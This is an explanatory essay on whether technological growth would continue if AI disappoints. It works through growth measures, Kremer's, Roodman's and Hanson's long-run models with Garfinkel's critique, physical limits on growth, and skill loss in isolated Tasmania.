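# Is technological growth bound to continue, and could it stall if AI disappoints?

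## What it means for technological growth to be overdetermined

Technological growth is the increase in what people can do with their tools, methods and organisation. For most of history it was too slow to notice, but since the Industrial Revolution it has been fast enough to change a country within one lifetime, and people have come to expect it to continue. Some writers share this expectation because they think several separate forces drive growth, so the failure of any one technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), would not stop it. Others answer that growth has stalled and even reversed before, and that without AI it could level off within a century or two.

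Serious forecasts of growth vary widely. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) found it plausible that AI would push world growth above 30 percent a year by 2100, but also found stagnation highly plausible.

### Capability and its measures

Technological capability means what a society can do with its tools, methods and organisation, whether or not it chooses to do it. This definition is deliberately broad. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) counts as technology all practically useful information that people can pass on through culture. This includes language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors. A country that could build a reactor but decides not to still has the capability, though it may lose it once its engineers retire.

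Nobody can measure capability directly, so economists use stand-ins. The simplest is output per person, which is the value of everything a country produces in a year (its gross domestic product, or GDP) divided by its population. The other is total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, which is the usual stand-in for the level of technology. Economists calculate its growth by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from the growth in output. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent, and that capital earns a third of national income and labour two thirds. Weighted by those shares, the inputs account for (1/3 × 3) + (2/3 × 1), or about 1.7 percentage points of the growth. The remaining 1.3 points count as growth in total factor productivity.

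Both measures have faults. Output per person rises when a country discovers oil or builds more of its existing kinds of machines. Total factor productivity excludes the effect of extra machines, but because it is calculated as a remainder, it includes every error in the other figures. It also falls in recessions, when factories stand idle even though technology has not declined. Neither measure captures capabilities that a society has but doesn't use, and neither reveals much about particular inventions. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* concedes that even a hundredfold rise in world output would not settle whether people had reached the stars or learned to upload their brains.

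The case for using these measures anyway is that hand-picking a few fast-moving fields is worse. Anyone who tracks only computer chips, for example, will conclude that all technology is advancing quickly. Bostrom suggests economic growth as a better index because it weights each productive innovation by its economic importance.

Most countries grow largely by copying technology from abroad. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, cite estimates that foreign technology contributes around 90 percent or more of technology-based productivity growth in most countries, and that the seven largest industrialised countries accounted for about 84 percent of the world's research spending in 1995. The frontier consists of the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest output per person. Economists typically use the United States to represent it. A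 poor country can grow quickly for decades while the frontier stands still, so only growth at the frontier shows that someone is learning to do new things.

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, such as electricity or computers. The failure of one product among thousands would hardly affect overall growth, but AI's failure could slow it a great deal if AI is the next general-purpose technology and no other is close behind.

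### Three claims about growth

People who predict that technology will keep growing may mean any of three things:

1. Growth continues at a constant percentage rate. This is exponential growth, and its doubling time stays the same.
2. Growth accelerates, so that the percentage rate itself goes up. When the rate rises with size, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the growth is hyperbolic.
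3. Growth never meets a ceiling, meaning a finite level that capability approaches and does not pass.

The historical record gives some support to the first two, depending on the starting date. Davidson points out that output per person at the frontier has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up, while total world output has grown at an increasing rate over the last 10,000 years. Davidson puts some weight on both trends, but more on the constant one for the near future, because its data are more recent and better.

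Small differences in a constant rate add up. The doubling time at a yearly growth rate g is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which gives:

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Growth over 100 years | Growth over 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 70 years | 2.7 times | 7 times |
| 2 percent | 35 years | 7.2 times | 52 times |
| 3 percent | 23 years | 19 times | 369 times |

The claim about ceilings is weaker than it sounds, because an economy can stagnate without ever reaching one. An economy that starts at 100 units and adds 2 every year forever has no ceiling, but its growth rate falls from 2 percent in the first year to 1 percent after 50 years and 0.2 percent after 450. People living in its fifth century would reasonably say that it had stagnated, since stagnation is a long period in which the growth rate is close to zero.

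The two camps disagree about whether growth at the frontier will stay well above zero for the next century or two, which is a more modest claim than any of the three. It might stay there even if the rate halved, and even if there is a ceiling a few thousand years off.

### The proposed drivers

An outcome is overdetermined when it has several causes, each of which would be enough to produce it alone. The textbook case is a firing squad. Any one of the bullets would have killed the prisoner, so if one rifle jams the result is the same. To call technological growth overdetermined is to claim that it has several drivers of this kind. Writers on the subject propose at least five:

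- More people have more ideas, and for most of history more ideas in turn fed more people.
- Existing knowledge recombines. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay by the founders of an AI company, describe inventions as a tree in which each one depends on others: no telescope before ground lenses, no electric light before generators. A larger stock of parts also allows more combinations. Ten parts make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.
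- Firms pursue profit. *Inventing Modern Invention* (2024), a study of 1.6 million American patents, dates to the early 1920s a rapid shift from lone craftsmen to teams of engineers, and credits the shift to corporate research laboratories.
- States compete. Milner and Solstad followed twenty major technologies through nearly 160 countries and two centuries, and found that countries adopted them faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. Their explanation is that governments normally give in to the domestic interests that new technology threatens, and stop giving in when they fear falling behind a rival. (Their evidence concerns the adoption of technology, and says less about invention.)
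- Several separate technical routes often lead to the same power, so a dead end on one of them costs time and little else.

The best evidence for this kind of redundancy comes from inventions that several people made at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Potter looked for parallel work on about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970. In 105 cases, someone else had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. In 72 cases, there was more than one success or near-success.

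Ordinary ideas are much less likely to be discovered by more than one team. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviewed studies of scientific papers and estimated a roughly 2 to 3 percent chance that another team independently makes a given discovery at about the same time. If that is treated as a yearly rate, an abandoned idea has a 54 to 67 percent chance of still being missing twenty years later. For an idea that everyone can see is important, the rate might be nearer 10 percent a year, which lowers that chance to 12 percent. Clancy concludes that the core of human knowledge is robust while its finer details depend on luck, and that the fragile part is the work whose importance nobody sees in advance. Potter doubts that this last risk is large, since the 190 inventions include some whose importance emerged only later, but a list of famous inventions can't include the ones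 that everyone missed.

Bell and Gray could stand in for each other, but they worked in the same country in the same decade, with the same electrical science, patent office and potential customers. Parallel invention shows that growth can survive the loss of any one inventor, but very little about whether it could survive the loss of the conditions that produced them both.

Barnett and colleagues go further and argue that the whole path of technology is more or less fixed. They note that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years of separation, both had irrigation, currency, monumental stone buildings and professional armies. *No True Scotland*, an essay on the history of technology, replies that premodern societies took a wider range of technological paths than they suggest. It adds that if historians count only societies with certain technologies as civilisations, the finding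 that all civilisations converged on those technologies is circular. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, also replies to Barnett and colleagues that people can still steer which technologies come first. These are good objections to a fixed path, but they have little bearing on whether growth will continue, because a society could be certain to keep inventing things even if no particular invention were certain.

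### Why the drivers must be independent

Suppose, for illustration, that technological growth has five drivers, that any one of them can sustain it alone, and that each has a 0.2 probability of failing over some period. If the failures are independent, the probability that all five fail and growth stops is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03 percent.

The result changes if the five drivers share a common cause of failure, one event or condition that would disable them all at once, as a crate of damp cartridges would disable every rifle in the firing squad. If that common cause has a probability of 0.1, the total probability of failure becomes 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.00032), or just over 10 percent, about three hundred times higher than without it. Doubling the number of drivers to ten cuts the independent part to about one in ten million, but the total is still 10 percent.

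The sum also rests on the assumption that one driver is enough. Rivalry between states may achieve nothing without people who have ideas, and ideas may go nowhere without someone to pay for their development. The answer changes a great deal if growth needs several drivers together:

| Drivers that growth needs | Chance that growth stops, independent failures | The same, with a common cause at 0.1 |
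|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 0.03 percent | 10 percent |
| Any three of five | 6 percent | 15 percent |
| All five | 67 percent | 71 percent |

In the bottom row, each additional driver is another thing that can go wrong rather than a source of safety. So besides showing that growth has many drivers, we need to show that each could sustain growth without the others and that nothing plausible would stop them all at once before we can call it overdetermined.

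A global catastrophe is the obvious candidate for a common cause. A shrinking population is another, since it would reduce the number of both inventors and customers. Bostrom adds a political cause in a shorter essay also called *The Future of Humanity*. In the past, when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept growing and eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. A single world government would have no outside competitor, so one bad policy could hold everywhere.

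### Bostrom's four futures

The longer of Bostrom's two essays sorts the possible futures of humanity into four families. In the first, extinction, the species dies out or turns into something else. In recurrent collapse, civilisation never escapes a cycle of falling and recovering. In a plateau, capability levels off near the present level or somewhat above it, and stays there. Posthumanity covers any level of technological or economic development that would radically change the human condition, whether people reach it slowly or suddenly.

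Bostrom thinks that recurrent collapse and plateau both become less likely over longer periods. An endless cycle needs a cause of collapse that strikes every advanced civilisation, that none learns to prevent, and that never kills everyone. If each cycle carries some chance of a breakout, upward or downward, the cycle will almost surely end, unless that chance shrinks fast enough from one cycle to the next. A plateau is a little more likely to last, because a very stable political system might maintain it.

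This rests on what Bostrom calls the Technological Completion Conjecture, the idea that if efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The short-term direction of research would then affect only when capabilities arrive and in what order. People would eventually reach a neglected capability by some indirect route, or general progress would make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort was enough. Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false, since some possible technology might be too hard to develop however long people tried, or nobody might ever try to develop it.

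Bostrom considers three possible explanations for a plateau. One is that humanity chooses to stop. Another is that the laws of nature allow little beyond what exists today, but he replies that known physics appears to permit posthuman forms of organisation and shows no fundamental obstacle to the technologies that would build them.

The second explanation is that the remaining technologies are possible but too difficult. If developing them takes a great many hard steps, each feasible once people have taken the one before, the difficulty only means that progress will take a long time. A permanent halt would require a different kind of difficulty, such as machines so complex and so intolerant of error that engineers could neither build them by trial and error nor test their parts separately. Bostrom grants that some technologies may be like this. But a plateau would require barriers on every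 route to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, and Bostrom finds that unlikely.

These replies make a fairly convincing case that progress would not stop for ever, but they are much less useful for judging when it would happen. Bostrom says openly that timescales are not his concern at that point, and a stall of a thousand years is compatible with everything in the argument. The second reply also assumes that people will keep taking the steps, and if each step takes more effort than the last, a constant number of researchers will take them more and more slowly. The conjecture applies only if research does not effectively cease, which is a large part of what the pessimists doubt.

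### How long 2 percent growth can last

Growth at today's rate cannot go on indefinitely. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that at 2 percent a year, a rough figure for the frontier, the world economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. Nobody could leave the Milky Way in that time without travelling faster than light, and the galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, even on a generous estimate of its mass and the assumption that all of it is hydrogen. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's.

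Growth in energy use would reach a limit sooner. Karnofsky notes that if energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, humanity would need the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. If humanity stayed on Earth, such growth would make the planet's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the source of the energy, according to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*.

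The natural objection is that value does not have to consist of matter or energy. A better song uses no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky responds in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* with a deliberately extravagant case. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, that every second of a whole year is that valuable, and that one person for every atom in the galaxy lives such a year. At 2 percent annual growth, the economy would reach that total in about 9,150 years, and 1,200 years later it would have to be some 20 billion times larger. Karnofsky offers this as a reason to think that nobody should expect such growth, not as proof that it is impossible.

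That seems right, so growth almost certainly can't continue at a constant rate forever. The dispute is over how near the limit is. The optimists would be right for all practical purposes if it were 8,000 years away, but not if it were 150 years away.

Atoms and stars cannot settle that. Past interruptions of growth are better evidence, and four questions help to establish what each of them is worth:

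- What caused growth to stop? The loss of one driver while the others kept running is a different matter from a common cause that took out several.
- How far did the stop reach? It may have affected one technology, one society or the whole frontier. Bostrom observes that every collapse in history so far has been local, with other societies left to carry on.
- How long did it last? At 2 percent a year, a lost century costs a factor of seven in output.
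- Did growth recover, and where did the recovery come from? Some societies may have rebuilt from their own resources, while others got lost skills back from neighbours who had kept them. A world economy that stalled as a whole would have no neighbours.

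## World population and output since 10,000 BC

World population is the longest record of what people can do with their technology. It was about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1, 900 million in 1800 and just over 8 billion in 2023. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so a larger population usually meant that people had found ways to get more food from the same planet. Population is therefore a fair proxy for technology over most of the period, and it covers the whole world instead of a single society.

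*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) estimates that world population growth rose from about 0.005 percent a year after 10,000 BC to 0.06 percent after AD 1, 0.8 percent around 1900 and 2 percent in the 1960s. Animal populations with a limited food supply, by contrast, grow more slowly as their numbers rise. Kremer's explanation for the difference gives optimists about technological growth their best structural argument, because it depends on people and not on any particular invention.

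### Kremer's feedback between people and ideas

The simple version of the model takes four steps:

1. Output depends on technology and people. Kremer writes it as Y = A·p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent α is below 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Income per person is then A / p^(1−α).
2. Income stays near subsistence. When it rises above some level ȳ, population grows until income has fallen back to ȳ. This is the old assumption of Thomas Malthus, and it means that technology sets the size of the population: p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)). If α is two thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people.
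3. More people produce more ideas. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and an invention costs the same to make however many people go on to use it. Technology therefore grows at the rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person.
4. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Its growth rate is therefore k·p, where k = g/(1−α), and a population twice as large grows twice as fast.

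As an equation, this is dp/dt = k·p². The solution is 1/p(t) = 1/p₀ − k·t, where p₀ is the starting population. The inverse of population falls in a straight line and reaches zero after 1/(k·p₀) years, when population becomes infinite.

Kremer's regression of growth on population gives a k of about 0.52 percentage points per billion people. World population reached 1 billion in about 1818, and from that point the model has it reaching infinity in 1/0.0052, or roughly 190, years. The first doubling takes half of that time, about 95 years. The next takes 48 years, then 24, then 12, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 190 years. The real population took about 112 years to go from 1 billion to 2 billion and another 44 to reach 4 billion, which is fairly close to the model. It then took 48 years to reach 8 billion, twice as long as in the model.

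Nobody believes in an infinite population, of course. The date is useful as a deadline by which one of the assumptions has to fail.

The assumption that ideas stay equally easy to find looks weak. Kremer, following the economist Charles Jones, also considers a version in which technology makes further progress harder. In this version, the growth rate of technology is g·p / A^β, where a higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. With α at two thirds, the growth rate of population then rises with p^(1−β/3). If β is 1, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, and population growth still accelerates, but less sharply. The acceleration disappears when β reaches 3.

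That threshold is uncomfortably close to an estimate of 3.1 for American research between 1930 and 2015, which Roodman (2020) cites in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. But an α of two thirds gives land a third of output, which Kremer calls generous. If the model includes capital and land's share is a tenth, the threshold for β rises to 10. The feedback can therefore continue even if ideas are quite hard to find, as long as extra output still leads to more people.

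### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The forecast of an infinite population is older than Kremer's model. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who were engineers and not economists, fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population. They offered no economic model, just a formula, which Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025) give in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* as:

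P(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The date 2026.87 is Friday 13 November 2026. Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the choice of day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

For 1960, the time remaining is 66.87 years. Raising this to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion people. For 2020, only 6.87 years remain, and the same steps give 26.6 billion. The table compares the formula's results with Kremer's figures up to 1990 and the approximate count for 2020.

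| Year | Formula | Estimate or count |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.36 billion | 0.43 billion |
| 1900 | 1.48 billion | 1.63 billion |
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.02 billion |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.33 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

The formula matched world population closely for thirty years after its publication, and was slightly too low in 1990. Population growth had already been slowing by then, having peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968, and it has now fallen to half that rate. The slowdown didn't immediately make the formula too high because growth in the years around the peak had put the population ahead of the curve, and the curve didn't catch up until the mid-1990s.

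After that the two separated quickly. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which comes to 1.5 percent in 1960 and 14 percent in 2020. At 14 percent a population doubles about every five years, which no plausible number of births could sustain, so the population had to depart from the curve. But biology explains only why growth could not keep accelerating, not why the growth rate then fell. Only 8.06 billion people were alive in 2023, according to the World Bank figures that Yakovenko uses.

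### Richer people had fewer children

The simple model assumes that population adjusts to income instantly. In Kremer's fuller version, population takes time to adjust and can grow only so fast. As population rises, technology improves faster, until population growth can no longer keep up. Income per person then rises above subsistence and keeps rising.

At low incomes, extra income raises population growth, partly because fewer people die, but above a certain level it lowers population growth. Kremer cites several reasons from earlier research: time becomes more valuable as wages rise, parents spend more on educating each child, women can earn more outside the home, and the way money passes between generations changes. Above that income level, further technological progress makes people richer and slows population growth.

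Events have gone much as this version describes. World fertility fell from 4.97 births per woman in 1950–55 to 2.47 in 2015–20, according to United Nations figures that Roodman quotes. Kremer was writing 25 years after population growth peaked, so his model explains the change but did not forecast it. In the model, the feedback broke down because it had made people rich, without any famine or environmental collapse.

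How technology grows afterwards depends on whether ideas get harder to find. If they don't, a large, steady population is enough to keep technology growing at g·p. If they do, a steady population can still advance technology without limit, but the growth rate falls towards zero.

### Roodman's model of world output

Population stopped being a good measure of capability once income began to rise, so Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) uses gross world product, the GDP of the whole world. The series, in 1990 dollars, runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The starting figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 each. For most of the series, output is little more than population multiplied by a constant.

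In simplified form, Roodman's equation for the growth rate of output Y is:

growth rate = s·Y^B + δ + a random shock

Here s is a constant, δ allows for a steady gain or loss that does not depend on size, and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Growth is exponential apart from the shocks if B is zero, but if B is above zero, it accelerates and the curve tends towards infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output multiplies the size-dependent part of the growth rate by about 1.5.

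Roodman uses mathematics that economists developed to price stock options, in which each shock changes the starting point for everything that follows. In this model, an epidemic can delay inventions many centuries later. Earlier curve-fitting had mostly treated a plague or a war as a temporary deviation from a smooth curve.

Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion of output merely possible, rather than inevitable, but it made very little difference. Starting from the output of 2019, the fitted model gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and a chance of only 1 in 10⁶⁹ that no explosion ever comes. Starting from the output of 10,000 BC, the median date is 1527, but the timing varies widely. In one of twenty sample runs, output explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it still has not exploded by AD 5000. So even a model in which take-off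 is practically certain allows delays of thousands of years.

Roodman also tested whether the model could have predicted the Industrial Revolution. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the outcomes simulated from data up to 1700, so only about one run in twenty was higher. Output in 1870 and 1913 also came in above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those predictions included the earlier surge. Chance might explain one such result, but three in a row suggest that something in the growth process had changed. All four output figures since 1990 have been low relative to the model's simulations.

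Recent growth has fallen well short of the curve. With B at 0.55 and an explosion in 2047, the smooth version of the curve implies growth of about 6.5 percent in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7 percent a year. The equation depends only on the size of the economy, so it doesn't account for the fact that since the 1960s, extra output has mostly not led to extra people.

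Roodman does not believe in infinite output either. He concludes, more modestly, that the human economy is unstable. Economists get constant growth in standard models by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If output instead feeds back into every input, steady growth becomes almost impossible, and the inputs either explode or decay together. In Roodman's simulations, two Stone Age economies start with the same population and differ by about 0.3 percent in their other inputs. The slightly richer one takes off around 1800, while the other never escapes poverty. When Roodman adds natural resources that the economy uses up, the explosion turns into a collapse.

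These are illustrations. Roodman chose the numbers to produce a take-off at about the right time, and the simulated people never change their behaviour when resources run short. Still, they count against reading the long record as a guarantee of growth, because the mechanism behind the acceleration can also work in reverse.

### One curve or several

All of this assumes that growth accelerated before the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that anyone knows whether it did. As far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote the standard atlas of historical population, joke that they did "not often" pull their numbers out of the sky.

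Other studies provide little independent support because they use the same numbers. DeLong (1998) built a series for world output from Kremer's population figures, and Hanson (2000) used DeLong's series, changing only the figures before 10,000 BC.

Garfinkel thinks a single transition explains the data at least as well as a long acceleration. On this view, growth was slow and irregular for thousands of years, then some barrier fell or some new feedback began, and growth became fast within a few centuries. Garfinkel says most leading economic historians explain the Industrial Revolution this way. Garfinkel also fitted an equation like Roodman's to population figures up to 1700 only, and got an exponent between −0.2 and 0.5. Since that range includes zero, the pre-industrial data do not establish that growth was accelerating.

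In the discussion under Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration with a rough calculation. He assumed that population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. Kremer's figures show only 3.6-fold growth between AD 1 and 1700, a rate that would still imply about 1,800-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, but they show an increase of about 40-fold for that period. If the figures are right, growth was slower in the earlier period.

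But Christiano accepted that this depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. If 212 million people were alive then instead of 170 million, the population only doubled by 1500. At that rate, it would have grown a hundredfold in the 10,000 years before AD 1, which is hard to distinguish from fortyfold growth with data this poor.

Two 2025 re-examinations of the population data agree only about the modern period. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues combine estimates from many sources into 206 smoothed data points and find that von Foerster's curve fits well from about 1680 to 1966, after which the growth rate steadily declines. Yakovenko also finds a change of pace, in about 1693, when the yearly increase in population roughly quadrupled. Yakovenko calculates that about 0.8 billion people would be alive today if the older pattern had continued.

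Before 1680, however, Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues find accelerating growth from 10,000 to 5500 BC and a constant growth rate from AD 1100 to 1680, while Yakovenko finds a constant rate in the earlier period and acceleration in the later one. This disagreement is a good reason to take Garfinkel's doubts about the data seriously. The break near 1700 favours a transition over one unbroken curve, although Yakovenko's fit still has growth accelerating slowly for more than four thousand years beforehand.

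Roodman's main reply to Garfinkel was that the essay often tested the wrong claim. Kremer's simple model requires an exponent of exactly 1, which means the growth rate is proportional to size. Acceleration towards a finite date requires only an exponent above zero, so evidence against an exponent of 1 is not evidence against one of 0.55. Garfinkel agreed that zero was the more important threshold. Roodman's reply is correct, but an estimate that runs from −0.2 to 0.5 can't settle whether the exponent is above zero.

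Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, had already proposed a different shape. Hanson divides history into a few long periods, each with its own constant rate of growth:

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

A new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and takes over once it is large enough. Hanson's curve misses the data by 1.7 percent on average, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola, partly because it has more adjustable parameters. The estimate that output doubles every 6.3 years under industry also looks doubtful now. World output was doubling roughly every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and Hanson expected that time to shorten, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

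If another growth mode followed, with a jump as large as the previous ones, output would double every week or two. For this reason, Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that replacing the smooth curve with separate modes does not remove the case for a future explosion. It does weaken the case, because Hanson has only two jumps between human economies to extrapolate from, or three if the growth of animal brains is counted. His model also has no mechanism that produces the next jump, and Roodman objects that, taken literally, it implies the beginnings of every economic revolution were already present among our distant ancestors.

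The choice between these shapes matters more for the chance of explosive growth than for the risk of stagnation. All of them allow for a long stretch of slow growth, and we can't predict when the next acceleration will come by fitting any of them to past data alone.

### How much depended on any one technology

Kremer's and Roodman's equations don't include any particular invention. The A in Kremer's model covers crop varieties, tools, accounting and everything else that helps people produce more, so losing any one of these would lower A somewhat and delay growth. Similarly, the economic historian Anton Howes argued in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay that every innovation gives a finite boost. The first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain a lot, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm has a tractor. Long-run growth is then a series of such boosts, which looks exponential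 when they come close together and like stagnation when they are far apart.

This supports the optimists about ordinary technologies. It supports them less about the very largest ones if Hanson is right that only a handful of changes in history altered the rate of growth. Farming was one, and nothing comparable followed for about six thousand years. But a world that missed its next transition would not necessarily stagnate, because in Hanson's model it would keep growing at its existing rate.

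World population growth has also slowed for very long periods. In Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 200 BC, and did not grow that fast again until after AD 1000. It did not grow between AD 200 and 400, and was slightly lower in 1400 than in 1200, after the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. It also did not grow between 1600 and 1650, a period that included the Thirty Years' War and the collapse of the Ming dynasty.

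Garfinkel is right to distrust the early figures, and wars and plagues can reduce the population without destroying what the survivors know. Growth also resumed after every slowdown, without outside help. But if the figures are even roughly right, one slowdown lasted 1,200 years, and a delay that long now would make the pessimists right in practice.

The long record is weaker evidence that growth has several independent drivers. In Kremer's model, better technology feeds more people, more people have more ideas, and more ideas improve technology. These steps form a single loop, and growth accelerates only while all of them hold. A society could lose almost any invention without breaking the loop, but the acceleration would end if higher output stopped leading to more people. That link broke in the 1960s because of prosperity, rather than war, plague or the failure of a technology.

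Output has kept growing since then because people have become richer instead of more numerous. Some of that growth comes from countries such as China catching up with the frontier, which they can do only once. Sixty years is also short compared with past slowdowns, so it is weak evidence that growth will continue. Extra output no longer automatically leads to more inventors, so growth has to rely on the other drivers unless AI can do the work that those additional inventors would have done.

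## Tasmania and the loss of skills in small populations

If more people produce more ideas, a small, isolated population may produce too few to replace the skills it forgets. The standard example is Tasmania, an island a little smaller than Ireland off the south-east coast of Australia. People first walked there across a land bridge at least 34,000 years ago. After rising seas flooded the bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, the islanders, the palawa, had no known contact with outsiders until a Dutch expedition landed in 1642.

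Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that Tasmania's isolation made its people lose valuable technologies. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items, and men hunted with one-piece spears, rocks and throwing clubs. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of those items and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes. The Tasmanians could have lost these tools, or the mainlanders could have invented them after Tasmania was cut off. Only a loss would be a technological reversal, so it matters which explanation the evidence supports for each item.

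### Which losses are well attested

The evidence is best for bone tools, which Tasmanians were making at least 18,000 years ago. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, but only one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old. The bone tools disappear about 3,500 years ago.

The loss of fishing is more doubtful. Tasmanian sites from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago contain many fish bones, and Henrich cites an estimate that fish then supplied about a fifth of the meat people ate. The bones disappear by 3,800 years ago, and Europeans later reported that Tasmanians refused fish in disgust. But one critic argues that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich answers that seal bones continue into later layers while fish bones do not, though he allows that the Tasmanians may never have fished.

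The evidence that Tasmanians once made fitted clothing is indirect. Wear marks suggest that they used some of the vanished bone tools to make warm clothes, but Europeans saw only wallaby skins tied over the shoulders, with grease and ochre on bare skin. There is even less evidence that Tasmanians ever had boomerangs, nets or spear-throwers, which Henrich lists as either lost or never developed.

Kremer, following the writer Jared Diamond, adds fire-making to the list of missing technologies. Henrich leaves out this old claim, which is unreliable because an outsider who never sees anyone light a fire can't conclude that nobody knows how.

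Some skills improved over the same period. Stone tools became smaller and finer, and Kremer notes that the Tasmanians probably invented a crude boat about 4,000 years ago. Any explanation has to account for these gains as well as the losses.

### How copying can lose a skill

Henrich's explanation is a model of how people learn from each other:

1. Everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one.
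2. Most copies are worse. The most common result falls short of the original by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to learn.
3. The copies vary, with a spread β, so a few learners surpass the original through luck or experiment.
4. A larger group makes more copies, so its best copy is likely to be better, and the next generation learns from that one.

On average, the best of N learners is more skilled than the typical one by β·ln N. The average copy of that person falls short by α − 0.577β, because the few very good copies pull the average up a little. The change in average skill per generation is the difference between the two:

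change = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill therefore grows if N is above a critical size, N* = e^(α/β − 0.577), and decays if N is below it.

Henrich assumes a Tasmanian population of 4,000. Leaving out children, older people and one sex (since men and women did different work), he gets about 800 people who could learn a given skill from each other. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 4,000 such learners before the flood, that β is 1, and that α is 8 for a hard skill and 5 for an easy one.

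| Skill | Critical size | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to copy (α = 8) | about 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| Easy to copy (α = 5) | about 83 | +3.87 | +2.26 |

The same fall in population makes the hard skill decay while the easy one keeps improving, but more slowly. This could explain why stone tools got better as other technologies disappeared.

Henrich's model could also explain why the lost skills never came back. A small group can lose a skill by chance when the few people who have it fail to pass it on, but then somebody should have reinvented it during the next three thousand years. In the model, people can reinvent a skill repeatedly without keeping it, because each generation copies it a little worse.

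The model shows only that isolation could have caused such losses. Nobody can measure α or β for a skill that disappeared 3,500 years ago, and even the population is uncertain. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart (2024), in *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)*, worked backwards from the survivors of colonisation and estimated between 3,848 and 12,106 people. They conclude that the population was probably above the older estimates of 3,000 to 5,000 that Henrich relied on. If a fifth of the population were potential learners, as in Henrich's calculation, the highest estimate gives about 2,400 of them, enough for even the hard skill in the table to keep improving.

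### Whether isolation was the cause

Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave these things up because they were no longer worth the effort. Hunting seals and seabirds may have yielded more food for the time spent than fishing, and grease may have protected people from the weather better than clothing. Henrich responds by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where foragers lived on similar resources further from the equator. They fished with lines, nets and barbed spears, sewed capes from animal skins, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

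Another comparison covered the food-getting tools of 23 foraging peoples. The Tasmanians tied for last with the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two tropical islands who had little contact with the Australian mainland. All this counts against a harsh climate as the explanation, although two isolated peoples are a very small sample.

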